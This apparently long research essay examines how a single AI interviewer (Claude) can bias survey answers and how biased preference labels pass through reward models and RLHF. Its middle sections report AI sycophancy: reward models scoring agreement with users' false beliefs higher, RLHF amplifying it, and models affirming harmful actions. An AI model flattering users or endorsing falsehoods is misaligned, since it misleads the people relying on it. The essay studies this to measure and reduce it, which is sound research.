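When two hundred people conduct interviews, researchers can compare the answers each interviewer gets. Anthropic can't do this because Claude conducted all 80,508 interviews. Suppose 60% of users would tell a typical interviewer that they want AI to work with them instead of replacing them, but Claude's manner raises this to 70%. Researchers couldn't detect the extra ten points from the data, because any random half of the transcripts would show about 70%, as would another week of interviews.

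The earlier formula for the design effect gives a sense of how much this could matter. If Claude were a random draw from a population of interviewers with ρ = 0.02, then

80,508 / (1 + 80,507 × 0.02) ≈ 50

The interviews would fix the average answer no more precisely than about 50 independent ones, each with a different interviewer.

This result depends heavily on assuming that the interviewer was drawn at random. Anthropic chose Claude deliberately, and nobody has defined the population of interviewers it is supposed to represent, which might include other companies' models, other prompts for Claude, or people. The value of 0.02 comes from human interviewers conducting surveys. AI interviewers might differ from one another more than people do, or they might differ less, since developers train them on similar text and give them similar advice about interviewing. Over the range of ρ that Olson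 and her co-authors give for human interviewers, 0.001 to 0.20, the equivalent number of independent interviews falls from almost 1,000 to 5.

The figure of 50 also doesn't matter if a company only wants to know what its users tell Claude. Claude's manner is then part of what the company is measuring, and 80,508 interviews are plenty, although users who declined to take part might have answered differently. The problem arises when someone presents the result as what people want from AI regardless of who is asking.

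Comparing groups can remove an interviewer's influence if it is the same in each group. If Claude adds ten points to support for collaboration in both Germany and Japan, the difference between the two countries is still correct. But Claude may not interview equally well in 70 languages. Anthropic reports that people in East Asia worried less about surveillance than people in Western Europe (7% versus 17%). The difference could be real, or Claude might have probed differently in Japanese and Korean. Comparing regions can't separate these explanations when the language also changes.

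In a sense, respondents didn't all have the same interviewer. Claude's follow-ups depended on their answers, and it could draw on earlier conversations with people who had switched on its memory feature. A respondent who had spent months discussing a divorce with Claude might have had a rather different interview from a new user. These differences don't isolate the interviewer's effect, because Anthropic didn't assign them at random. If people with long histories give warmer answers, that may be because the people who like Claude most use it for longer.

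Replacing the model can change the interviewer between one study and the next. Shortly before their main study, Wuttke and colleagues tried switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 with the same prompts. The interviews got much worse. GPT-5 asked too many follow-up questions, which made the interviews unfocused and too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. Anthropic says it may compare the answers of people who take part in more than one study to see how their views change. If it has upgraded Claude in between, some of the change in their answers could come from the new interviewer.

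### Scale against shared understanding

Some qualitative researchers would object to these interviews even if Claude didn't influence the average answer. They regard an interview as a social encounter that depends on trust, respect and accountability, not just a way to extract information. When someone tells a historian about losing a job, both know what work means in a person's life, and each can ask what the other meant. A language model can reply fittingly without having lived through anything, so on this view the model and the person interviewed never share an understanding of the words in the transcript.

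The blogger said something similar to Claude, describing a conversation with a language model as "more like talking to yourself" than to an intelligent partner. But participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues felt that the chatbot was listening when it accurately paraphrased what they had said, though not when it made generic remarks. This suggests that people can find an AI interviewer attentive enough to talk to, though it doesn't prove that the chatbot understood them.

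Participants also drew conclusions from the decision to use a chatbot. Several brought up job interviews without being asked, and their trust depended on the stakes and on what using an AI interviewer suggested about the organiser. A company that uses a chatbot to ask about people's values may give the impression that it doesn't want to spend its own time listening. At Anthropic's scale, that is partly true, since one person spending five minutes on each transcript would need more than three years of full-time work to read all 80,508.

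Supporters of AI interviews compare them with fixed online surveys, which researchers usually use when they want to reach thousands of people. The economist Xavier Jaravel argues that a chatbot can collect much more detail than such a survey. He and a co-author concede, in a paper quoted by Fast Company Middle East, that AI-led interviews "never match the best human experts", and Jaravel agrees that the in-depth interviews used in ethnography are far superior.

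Two other projects give him some support. In a pilot by OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, about 79% of respondents agreed to discuss stress with a chatbot (*Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026)). People who began with a one-word answer often went on to describe how money, caregiving, health and work affected one another. In the German study, supporters of the SPD and FDP parties had fairly similar scores on immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters said about the topic and only 9% of what FDP supporters said. A developer who saw only the scores might think one rule about immigration would satisfy both groups for the same reasons.

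Anthropic's interviews also reached people whom a team of human interviewers would have struggled to find in a week, including a soldier in Ukraine and a former butcher in Chile. Some were candid about their own use of AI. One student said that telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner felt like an emotional affair. Comments like these can alert a developer to a problem nobody had anticipated. A single credible account is enough to justify looking further, so it matters little for this purpose that one interviewer asked all the questions. The shared interviewer matters much more when a company reports percentages, such as 11% of people wanting free time and 19% wanting to do better work.

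## How distorted answers pass into a trained model

A distorted answer matters to a chatbot's users only if it changes how the chatbot behaves. In RLHF it first has to get through the reward model, which cancels out some distortions and reproduces others. Most developers link annotators' choices to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

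Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives to outputs A and B, and P is the probability that an annotator picks A. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of −1.39 gives 20%. P depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

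### Random flips and systematic shifts

Suppose annotators would choose A over B 80% of the time, but 15% of labels flip at random because people misread something or click the wrong button. A keeps 85% of the labels it should get and gains 15% of those that should go to B:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

The reward model then learns a gap of 0.90 instead of 1.39, but A still scores higher. Random flips at a rate ε multiply the preference rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so they reverse a preference only if more than half the labels flip.

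A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. If 71% of labels favor an answer and 15% of labels are flipped, the true share is (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for DPO, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. At a flip rate of 15%, estimating the 80% takes about 2.6 times as many labels as it would take to get the same precision without flips.

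Suppose A agrees with a user's mistaken claim and B corrects it. Under an ideal protocol, annotators would slightly prefer the correction. The gap would be −0.3, and they would choose A 43% of the time. But the instructions stress friendliness, which adds 0.5 in A's favour. The gap becomes 0.2, so annotators now slightly prefer A and choose it 55% of the time.

Buying more labels makes this worse. With 100 labels, B still has about a 13% chance of winning a majority. With 1,000, the chance is below 0.1%, so the developer is almost certain to train on the wrong order.

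The reward model can learn this shift because the shift depends on something in the text. A reward model normally sees the conversation and one output, but not the annotator, the instructions or the screen. Suppose instead that the same push of 0.5 went to whichever output appeared on the left. Annotators would choose A 55% of the time when it was on the left and 31% of the time on the right. If the software randomises the sides, the average is 43%, the same as without the push.

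Randomising which side each output appears on turns a left-side bias into noise. If a newer model's outputs always appeared on the left, though, the reward model could learn to favour whatever distinguishes that model's writing. Randomising does not reduce a bias towards long or agreeable outputs, because an output is equally long and agreeable on either side.

A bias that shifts the whole rating scale can also disappear during training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models that learn from seven-step judgments, ranging from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". When the researchers moved some or all of the labels by one step, the models scored 0.81 to 0.85 on a standard test, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. These models learn where the boundaries between the steps lie, so they can adjust when annotators use the scale differently. The plain Bradley–Terry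 model has no such boundaries. A bias towards agreement is harder to absorb because it raises some outputs and not others.

Some distortions affect only part of the workforce, and the dataset doesn't record which part. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such unrecorded influences hidden context. It proves that standard preference learning combines answers across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

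Suppose annotators told to stress candour rank three outputs X, Y, Z, and those told to stress tact rank them Y, Z, X. If 60% get the candour instructions, X beats Y in 60% of their comparisons. But X's win rates add up to 1.2 (0.6 against each rival), while Y's add up to 1.4 (0.4 against X and 1 against Z). If annotators compare every pair equally often, Y gets the highest score. X would come first only if more than two-thirds of annotators had the candour instructions. The winner therefore depends on how the developer divided annotators between the two sets of instructions, and nobody can recover that division from the labels.

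### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, whose participants missed most of the swaps in their own choices, also tested how many labels can be wrong before a reward model performs worse. Wu took 160,800 comparisons released by Anthropic and reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu trained DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma, which has 2 billion, on each version, and tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels.

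The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when Wu reversed about 16% of labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, changed much less at low reversal rates. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the model with unaltered labels |
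|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this pattern. Randomly flipping labels shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps their signs, and accuracy depends only on the signs. Under the formula, the gap for an 80% preference halves when 22% of labels are flipped, which lies between Wu's two results.

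Accuracy also conceals changes that cancel out. With 30% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked about 20 pairs in 100 differently. Roughly 12 of these went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 4 points. (Two models trained on the unaltered labels from different random starts would presumably disagree on some pairs too.)

As the labels became less informative, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels carried no information about which response people preferred, but longer responses still tended to rank higher.

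Wu also reversed 30% of labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the widest score gaps left the signal largely intact, but reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. After the second reversal, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently, twice as many as after random flips at the same rate. Wu's explanation is that pairs with close scores provide a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns.

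That is a concern because a protocol probably has the most influence when people have no strong preference. But Wu's test is harsher than ordinary indecision, because Wu reversed the label on all of the closest pairs, while someone who can't choose between two responses will pick each about half the time.

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether a weaker signal leads to worse responses. In this method, a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick from sets of 1 to 64 of them. The reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored the selected responses. Selection raised that score by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained on unaltered labels, and by almost nothing when half of its training labels were reversed.

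Every reward model nevertheless gave its own choices higher scores as N grew. This is bound to happen, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would think selection was working. Wu's judge learned from the same annotators, so it would score any bias they shared as quality. Wu also didn't run full RLHF. Commercial reward models are usually much larger than these two and may tolerate more errors.

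Serious errors can go unnoticed in real datasets. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people discovered only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

Wu's percentages are in addition to errors already in Anthropic's data, and estimates of those errors vary widely. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on about 63% of comparisons, from which Wu infers a noise level of 10% to 15%. If researchers and annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in the same data at 39%. Each figure depends on what counts as an error, and some of the disagreement surely comes from people wanting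 different things.

Random flips are only a stand-in for interviewer effects or reconstructed memories. An interviewer who seems to disapprove of a view pushes many respondents the same way on the same subject. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depends on the content and on how the two responses compare. This is more realistic, but it still assumes that the annotator had a preference and that the protocol reversed it.

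Accuracy is an even worse guide to systematic shifts than to random flips. If the test labels come from the same protocol as the training labels, a reward model that has learned the shift will predict those test labels better, and a developer could mistake the higher accuracy for an improvement.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

When developers train the language model to score highly, they also limit how far it moves from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step:

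new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(β*r*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", *r* is the response's score, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

In the example of the user with the mistaken claim, we assume that the original model agrees with such claims 20% of the time. For simplicity, we also assume that all agreeing responses share one score and all corrections share another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting. The table compares the gap people would have produced under the ideal protocol with the gap the annotators produced.

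| Strength of training (β) | Agreement with a gap of −0.3 | Agreement with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 23% |
| 5 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 93% |

Annotators who favour agreement by only 55 to 45 can produce a model that agrees 93% of the time. Real scores vary within each group, so when training optimises strongly for the score, a few very high-scoring responses can affect the result more than the group average does. If the original model never agrees with a particular falsehood, training has no such responses to reinforce.

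Shapira and his co-authors looked for such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer, sometimes tentatively ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, which is somewhat reassuring. But on prompts where agreement had scored higher, sycophancy became more common as best-of-N selection chose among more responses. It became less common on the other prompts. On the full set of prompts, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

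These tests show that reward models can score agreement more highly and that optimisation strengthens this tendency. They don't trace the gap back to particular annotators. For that, Shapira and colleagues rely on a mathematical argument that assumes unlimited data and on earlier evidence about human choices. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports that annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

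Annotators may favor responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the problem should be worse when people rate responses to their own prompts, as in PRISM, where participants wrote the opening messages themselves. Shapira and his co-authors offer this as a conjecture. Researchers could test it by having other people rate the same conversations.

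Sycophancy is common in current models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or harm. In its experiments, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility. The comparison with people doesn't show how much of the difference comes from annotators' choices.

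### From a transcript to a principle

Interviews can also reach a model through written principles. The person who asked Claude for help with emails, for example, mentioned family only after a follow-up question. A developer could turn a summary of that interview into the principle "Choose the response that better protects the user's time with family" and have a language model use it to judge thousands of pairs of outputs.

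The follow-up question would then shift answers systematically. The principle favours a recognisable kind of response, so the reward model can learn the pattern, and more comparisons only make it clearer.

People can read a written principle and object to it, which is an advantage over a large set of labels. Nobody can spot a preference for agreement by reading the parameters of a reward model trained on those labels. No one appears to have traced a distortion from an interview to a trained model's behaviour, so the size of this effect is unknown.

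### From a transcript to a simulated person

A developer could also skip the principle, give the transcript to a language model and ask it to answer as the person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later.

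A language model given the full transcript in its prompt predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as their own second set of answers did. In November 2026, an updated version of the paper repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
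| Interview with 80% of the content removed | 67.1% |
| Summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The 85% figure overstates how informative the interviews were, though they clearly helped. Always giving the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale (59.3/79.5). In the newer results, the interview closed half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

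Summarising the interview reduced accuracy in predicting survey answers by less than one percentage point, so a summary can keep most of what helps with prediction. But the summary could still carry the interviewer's influence. In a pilot, transcripts from the AI interviewer were as useful for prediction as those from trained human interviewers who followed the same plan. However, two interviewers can collect equally useful facts about someone's work and religion and still get different answers about what that person values.

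Interviews did not help predict what people did in five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions differed from people's choices by an average of 0.28, which was no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without capturing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

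### Traits without decisions

A simulated annotator would have to do more than reproduce survey answers, because choosing between chatbot outputs often means trading one value against another. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) studied such trade-offs. A chatbot interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, asking ten main questions about topics such as their fears, boundaries and value conflicts, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

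| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Summary of the interview | 38.8% |
| Ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

An hour of interviewing was not reliably better than knowing nothing about the person. The study was small, but its margins of error rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than four fixed questions, which 26 of the participants also answered.

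Su and colleagues then had another language model look for the cause. In 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. Because this model knew the correct answers, the researchers also ran a check with the answers withheld. The model found relevant evidence for 52% of the pairs of person and dilemma, but the option that evidence favoured matched the person's choice only 35% of the time. Guessing the most common answer for those same pairs would have been right 48% of the time.

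The transcripts did contain information about personality. With the follow-ups added, GPT-5 could identify the Myers–Briggs personality type of 54% of people in two guesses, up from 33%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out traits rather than the policies people use to make decisions. For example, someone may describe themselves as loyal at length without revealing whether they would forgive an unreliable friend.

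Some participants may have had no policy to reveal. Each of five pairs of dilemmas presented the same trade-off in two forms, and people took the same position on both only 33% of the time. A change of setting can justify a different answer, but much of the inconsistency may come from preferences that people formed as they answered. GPT-5's predictions from the full interview were more consistent than people's actual answers, with the same position on both dilemmas in 48% of these pairs.

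Park and his co-authors probably had more success with survey answers partly because their interviews were longer and touched on some of the same topics. The transcripts contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Su and colleagues' dilemmas required choices that the interview had rarely covered.

When a transcript doesn't settle a choice, the language model has to fill the gap. In 31 of the 453 wrong predictions, the auditor found useful evidence in the transcript but judged that GPT-5 had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5 tended to predict that participants would follow the rules, repair the friendship or honour every obligation, when they had actually walked away or accepted a loss. A principle such as "be honest but kind" leaves a similar gap, because it doesn't settle whether to tell a user that their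 novel is bad. If a language model makes thousands of such decisions to produce training labels, the developer may be training on the model's values while attributing them to the people interviewed.

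## Ways to measure and reduce the distortion

Developers have the best chance of catching distorted answers before they train on them, while they can still change the questions and go back to the people who answered. Survey researchers, oral historians and AI researchers have developed checks for distortion. Most of these compare two answers that should match, so they miss any distortion that affects both equally.

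### Assigning interviewers at random

If researchers randomly assign respondents to interviewers, the groups should hold similar views, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the interviewers. Random assignment is expensive when human interviewers have to travel to distant respondents, but with chatbots it takes only a few lines of code.

Even with random assignment, a study needs enough people to detect a difference. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 interviews with university students they had randomly assigned to chat with a person or an AI about asking for academic help. (The paper shares three authors with *AInterviewer* and may describe the same pilot.) Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. The ratings showed no reliable difference between the groups, but the sample was too small to rule out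 a gap of up to three quarters of a point. Only people talking to the AI used the button to skip a question. They may have felt freer to refuse a machine, or they may have grown tired of it, since it asked more than twice as many questions.

Developers can also test an AI interviewer on simulated respondents before it interviews people. *InterviewPlayground* tested five AI interviewers, all built on the same model, with 450 people and with simulated respondents. Across 12 measures, including the number of leading questions, the simulated results had an average correlation of 0.86 with the human ones. One interviewer repeated itself so much that a person complained of hearing the same question for the sixth time, and a simulated respondent made almost the same complaint.

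The simulations were worse at predicting discomfort, with a correlation of 0.60. Uncomfortable simulated respondents tended to say that they didn't want to discuss something, while people often kept quiet and reported their discomfort in a survey afterwards. Simulation is a cheap way to find bad interviewing, but it can't measure how interviewing changes people, because each simulated respondent draws on 200 memories that a language model wrote in advance and a leading question doesn't change them.

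### Splitting the wording and order

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly give half the respondents one version of a question and half another. For example, Anthropic could have asked half its participants about their fears before their hopes. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* notes that AI interviewers can randomise the order of both questions and answer options, so this would take little extra work. The comparison would show how much the order affected the answers, but not which order produced better ones.

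For labelling, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing paraphrases of 10% to 15% of items. For example, they pair a request for steps to "hack a computer" with one for steps to "gain unauthorized access to a computer system". They reject pairing a question about whether a response is accurate with one about whether it is accurate and complete, because the second adds a criterion.

Equivalent wordings are hard to write. Ghafouri and his co-authors treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as interchangeable, but someone could find a cruel joke harmful without thinking it dangerous. They also call "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" logically equivalent. A chatbot that says nothing about the flaws in a user's novel arguably follows the second principle but not the first. If people respond differently to such a pair, they may be noticing a difference in meaning.

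They estimate that 1,000 pairs would take two to four hours of skilled work. That allows 7 to 14 seconds per pair, so a careful job would surely take much longer.

### Repeating items after a delay

The cheapest check that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to show annotators 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, a project buys 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, so repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

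They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even 20 give only a rough idea of one person's consistency. An annotator who repeats their answer 80% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of scoring 70% or lower on 20 repeats. Repeats are therefore better for judging a whole dataset than for deciding whom to dismiss. Repeats that come too soon may test whether people remember their earlier answer rather than whether they still agree with it.

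Consistency checks can't detect that people understand a question differently if each person answers it consistently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers again a week later and pass the check. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, although they might agree if they knew which meaning the developer intended.

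Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two other methods. One is differential item functioning analysis, which looks for items that groups answer differently even when their answers are otherwise similar. The other is to interview 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria. Their most thorough plan uses both methods, retests 20% to 30% of items after one or two weeks, and roughly doubles the cost of annotation.

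Discarding inconsistent annotators can create a new bias. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent annotators also rated harm higher. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and found that using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. A developer who filtered annotators this way could unintentionally make a chatbot stricter. Nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

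### Recording and reviewing the interview

Oral historians usually record who conducted an interview, when and where. Historians can compare Susan Hamlin's two accounts of slavery because they know Jessie Butler recorded one and Augustus Ladson the other. For an AI interviewer, the equivalent record would include the exact model, its full instructions and its settings. Guven and colleagues warn that companies update models without announcing it, so later respondents in a study may get a different interviewer. They avoided this by running a small downloadable model on their own equipment.

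Labelling projects can keep similar records. Eckman and colleagues urge developers to publish their instructions and screenshots of the labelling screen, and to explain how they selected annotators. This takes little effort and lets others look for an effect, but the records alone aren't enough to establish that there was one.

A developer also needs the full conversation, because a chatbot doesn't always follow its instructions. The one Zhang and colleagues tested often asked several questions at once after being told to ask one. Labelling each speaker in the transcript lets analysts check whose words their software is using. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* reports that, in one set of clinical interviews, a model using only the interviewer's turns scored 0.88, and one using only the participant's turns scored 0.85. Developers could run the same test on interviews about AI, but they would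 have to interpret the results carefully, because an interviewer that paraphrases people well repeats much of what they said.

For spoken interviews, a transcript may not be enough to establish what someone said. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) examined 66 outputs from AI-led voice interviews and called them "AI-mediated artifacts" because the study hadn't tested how faithfully they recorded what people said. An audio recording would settle many such doubts but is harder to make anonymous. Wuttke and colleagues kept transcripts of their voice interviews in Germany but no audio.

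Many oral historians also let narrators read and correct the transcript. Narrators can clarify what the recording leaves unclear, such as which of two brothers they meant. They may also remove something true but embarrassing, so an archive should keep both versions. The experiment by Barari and colleagues suggested that people may approve a summary without checking it closely. A developer could measure this by showing each person several summaries, only one from their own interview, and asking which ones fit. If people accept most of the others too, their approval is little evidence that their own summary is accurate.

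Interviewing the same person twice, with a different interviewer each time, can reveal differences that don't show up in a single transcript. Hamlin's case is hard to interpret because one interview came before the other. With many narrators, researchers could randomize which interviewer goes first, which would separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of having told the story before. This doubles the cost of interviewing, and some narrators won't return for the second interview.

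### An audit of two AI interviewers

A developer could combine several of these checks. For example, it could ask 2,000 people how chatbots should behave, randomly assigning half to a version of an AI interviewer that praises their answers and half to a version that doesn't. Two weeks later, it could interview 200 of the same people again.

One question is whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on moral issues, and about half of respondents say yes. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the two groups, is

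√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.0224

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when the versions have the same effect. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0224 ≈ 0.063

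The audit will therefore usually detect a difference of about 6 percentage points, such as 53% against 47%. Detecting a difference half that size requires four times as many people.

| Respondents per version | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points |
| 285 | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 4,000 | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points |

The first row applies if the developer wants to check a language that only a tenth of the respondents speak. The second row roughly matches the sample size of the German study, in which Wuttke and colleagues also tried a shorter and a longer set of instructions for their AI interviewer. They don't compare the two sets in their main results, and 571 people would have been too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

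If the developer compares answers to 20 questions at a 5% significance threshold, about one difference will look significant by chance even when the versions have identical effects. Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects for this but raises the detectable difference to about 9 points.

For the second interviews, the developer could randomly give 100 people the same version as before and 100 the other version. Both versions would have to stay unchanged for the two weeks. If 75% repeat their answer with the same version and fewer do with the other, changing the interviewer probably changed some answers. But with 100 people in each group, the developer could reliably detect only a gap of about 17 points or more. The second interviews are more useful for measuring how stable answers are overall. If 75% of all 200 people repeat their answer, the margin of error is about 6 points.

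At 15 minutes each, the 2,200 interviews would take 550 hours of respondents' time. At $15 an hour, the rate paid in *InterviewPlayground*, that comes to $8,250, not counting staff, recruitment fees or the cost of running the model. This is very little for a company that plans to interview tens of thousands of people.

The audit can't detect an influence that both versions share, and they could easily share one if they run on the same underlying model. Adding a group with human interviewers might reveal a shared influence, but those interviewers would also influence the answers. If the two versions' results differ by 8 points, the audit can't show which result is closer to what people thought beforehand, or whether they had thought about the question at all. It also leaves out people who refuse to talk to an AI.

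### Questions that help people remember

When an interview relies on memory, better questions can help people recall more. In 1984 the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher and their colleagues developed the cognitive interview for questioning witnesses to crimes. (Survey researchers also use the name for interviews that check how people understand a question.) The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene, remember their state of mind at the time, and report every detail, even trivial ones. The witness then retells the events in a different order and describes them from another person's point of view.

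A revised version raised the amount of correct information by 45%. The share of details that are correct is about the same as in a standard interview, so witnesses who recall more also tend to make more mistakes in total. The interviews take longer and require more skill.

An AI interviewer could use parts of this method. Before people describe a time when a chatbot let them down, the interviewer could ask them to recall where they were and what they were trying to do. This would give them cues without suggesting that they were frightened or angry. Asking what somebody else saw seems riskier because it invites guessing. The method is also meant for recalling events, and picturing the room where a conversation took place may not help someone remember the opinion they held then.

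Another approach is to ask people before they have had much time to forget. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed Descriptive Experience Sampling, in which a beeper goes off at random moments and participants note what they were experiencing just then. They usually collect about six moments and discuss them with a trained interviewer that day or the next. Few people are trained to conduct these interviews, so studies rarely include more than ten participants.

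*Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI interviewer, built with Hurlburt, that can question people right after the beep. The researchers first had a language model read transcripts of Hurlburt's interviews and imitate them, but it strayed from the moment of the beep, accepted vague answers and tried to please people.

They replaced the imitation with fixed steps. Before each question, the model rates the person's description on up to eleven qualities, such as whether it separates what was present at the beep from later reflection. It also keeps a list of what is confirmed, uncertain or ruled out, and treats new details as uncertain by default. Under its instructions, the model must not give generic praise or confirm people's interpretations, and must treat "I don't know" as useful information. These rules would have prevented several of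 the problems in the blogger's interview with Claude, if the model had followed them.

The researchers have tested the interviewer on simulated participants and on researchers, and Hurlburt has reviewed its transcripts, but they haven't yet formally compared it with expert interviewers. A random beep will seldom come while someone is thinking about how AI should behave, so a developer could adapt the method by starting an interview just after a conversation with a chatbot. This would reduce memory errors, but people wouldn't yet know whether the chatbot's advice had worked.

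### Training people to fit the algorithm

A developer can also change people's answers on purpose. RLHF algorithms use an assumed rule for how people turn their values into choices, and they infer the wrong values if people follow a different rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes getting people to choose by the assumed rule. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and his co-authors tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People watched two short paths and chose one.

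Suppose one path goes two steps straight towards the goal, and the other goes two steps away from it and picks up a coin. The direct path has earned −2 points so far and the detour −1, so a person who counts only points earned, a rule the researchers call partial return, should choose the detour. But the detour ends four steps further from the goal than the direct path, so its best possible final score is 3 points lower. A person who judges the quality of the decisions, a rule the researchers call regret, should therefore choose the direct path.

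The researchers tried to get people to use a particular rule by showing them the relevant score, training them to use the rule, or changing the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to count points earned, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage people to judge decisions, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

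| Change | Intended rule | People per group | Answers fitted the rule better | Reward model improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | Points earned | 39 (42 in control) | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the score | Decision quality | 43 (42 in control) | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people | Points earned | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Trained people | Decision quality | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Points earned | 10 | Yes | Yes |
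| Trained people, then changed the game | Decision quality | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Points earned | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Decision quality | 9 | Not reliably | Yes |

Training clearly changed people's choices within the same game, and rewording had a smaller effect. But the groups were tiny, and the reward model results are hard to interpret. In the changed game, for instance, training people to judge decisions improved the reward model even though their choices hadn't moved towards that rule.

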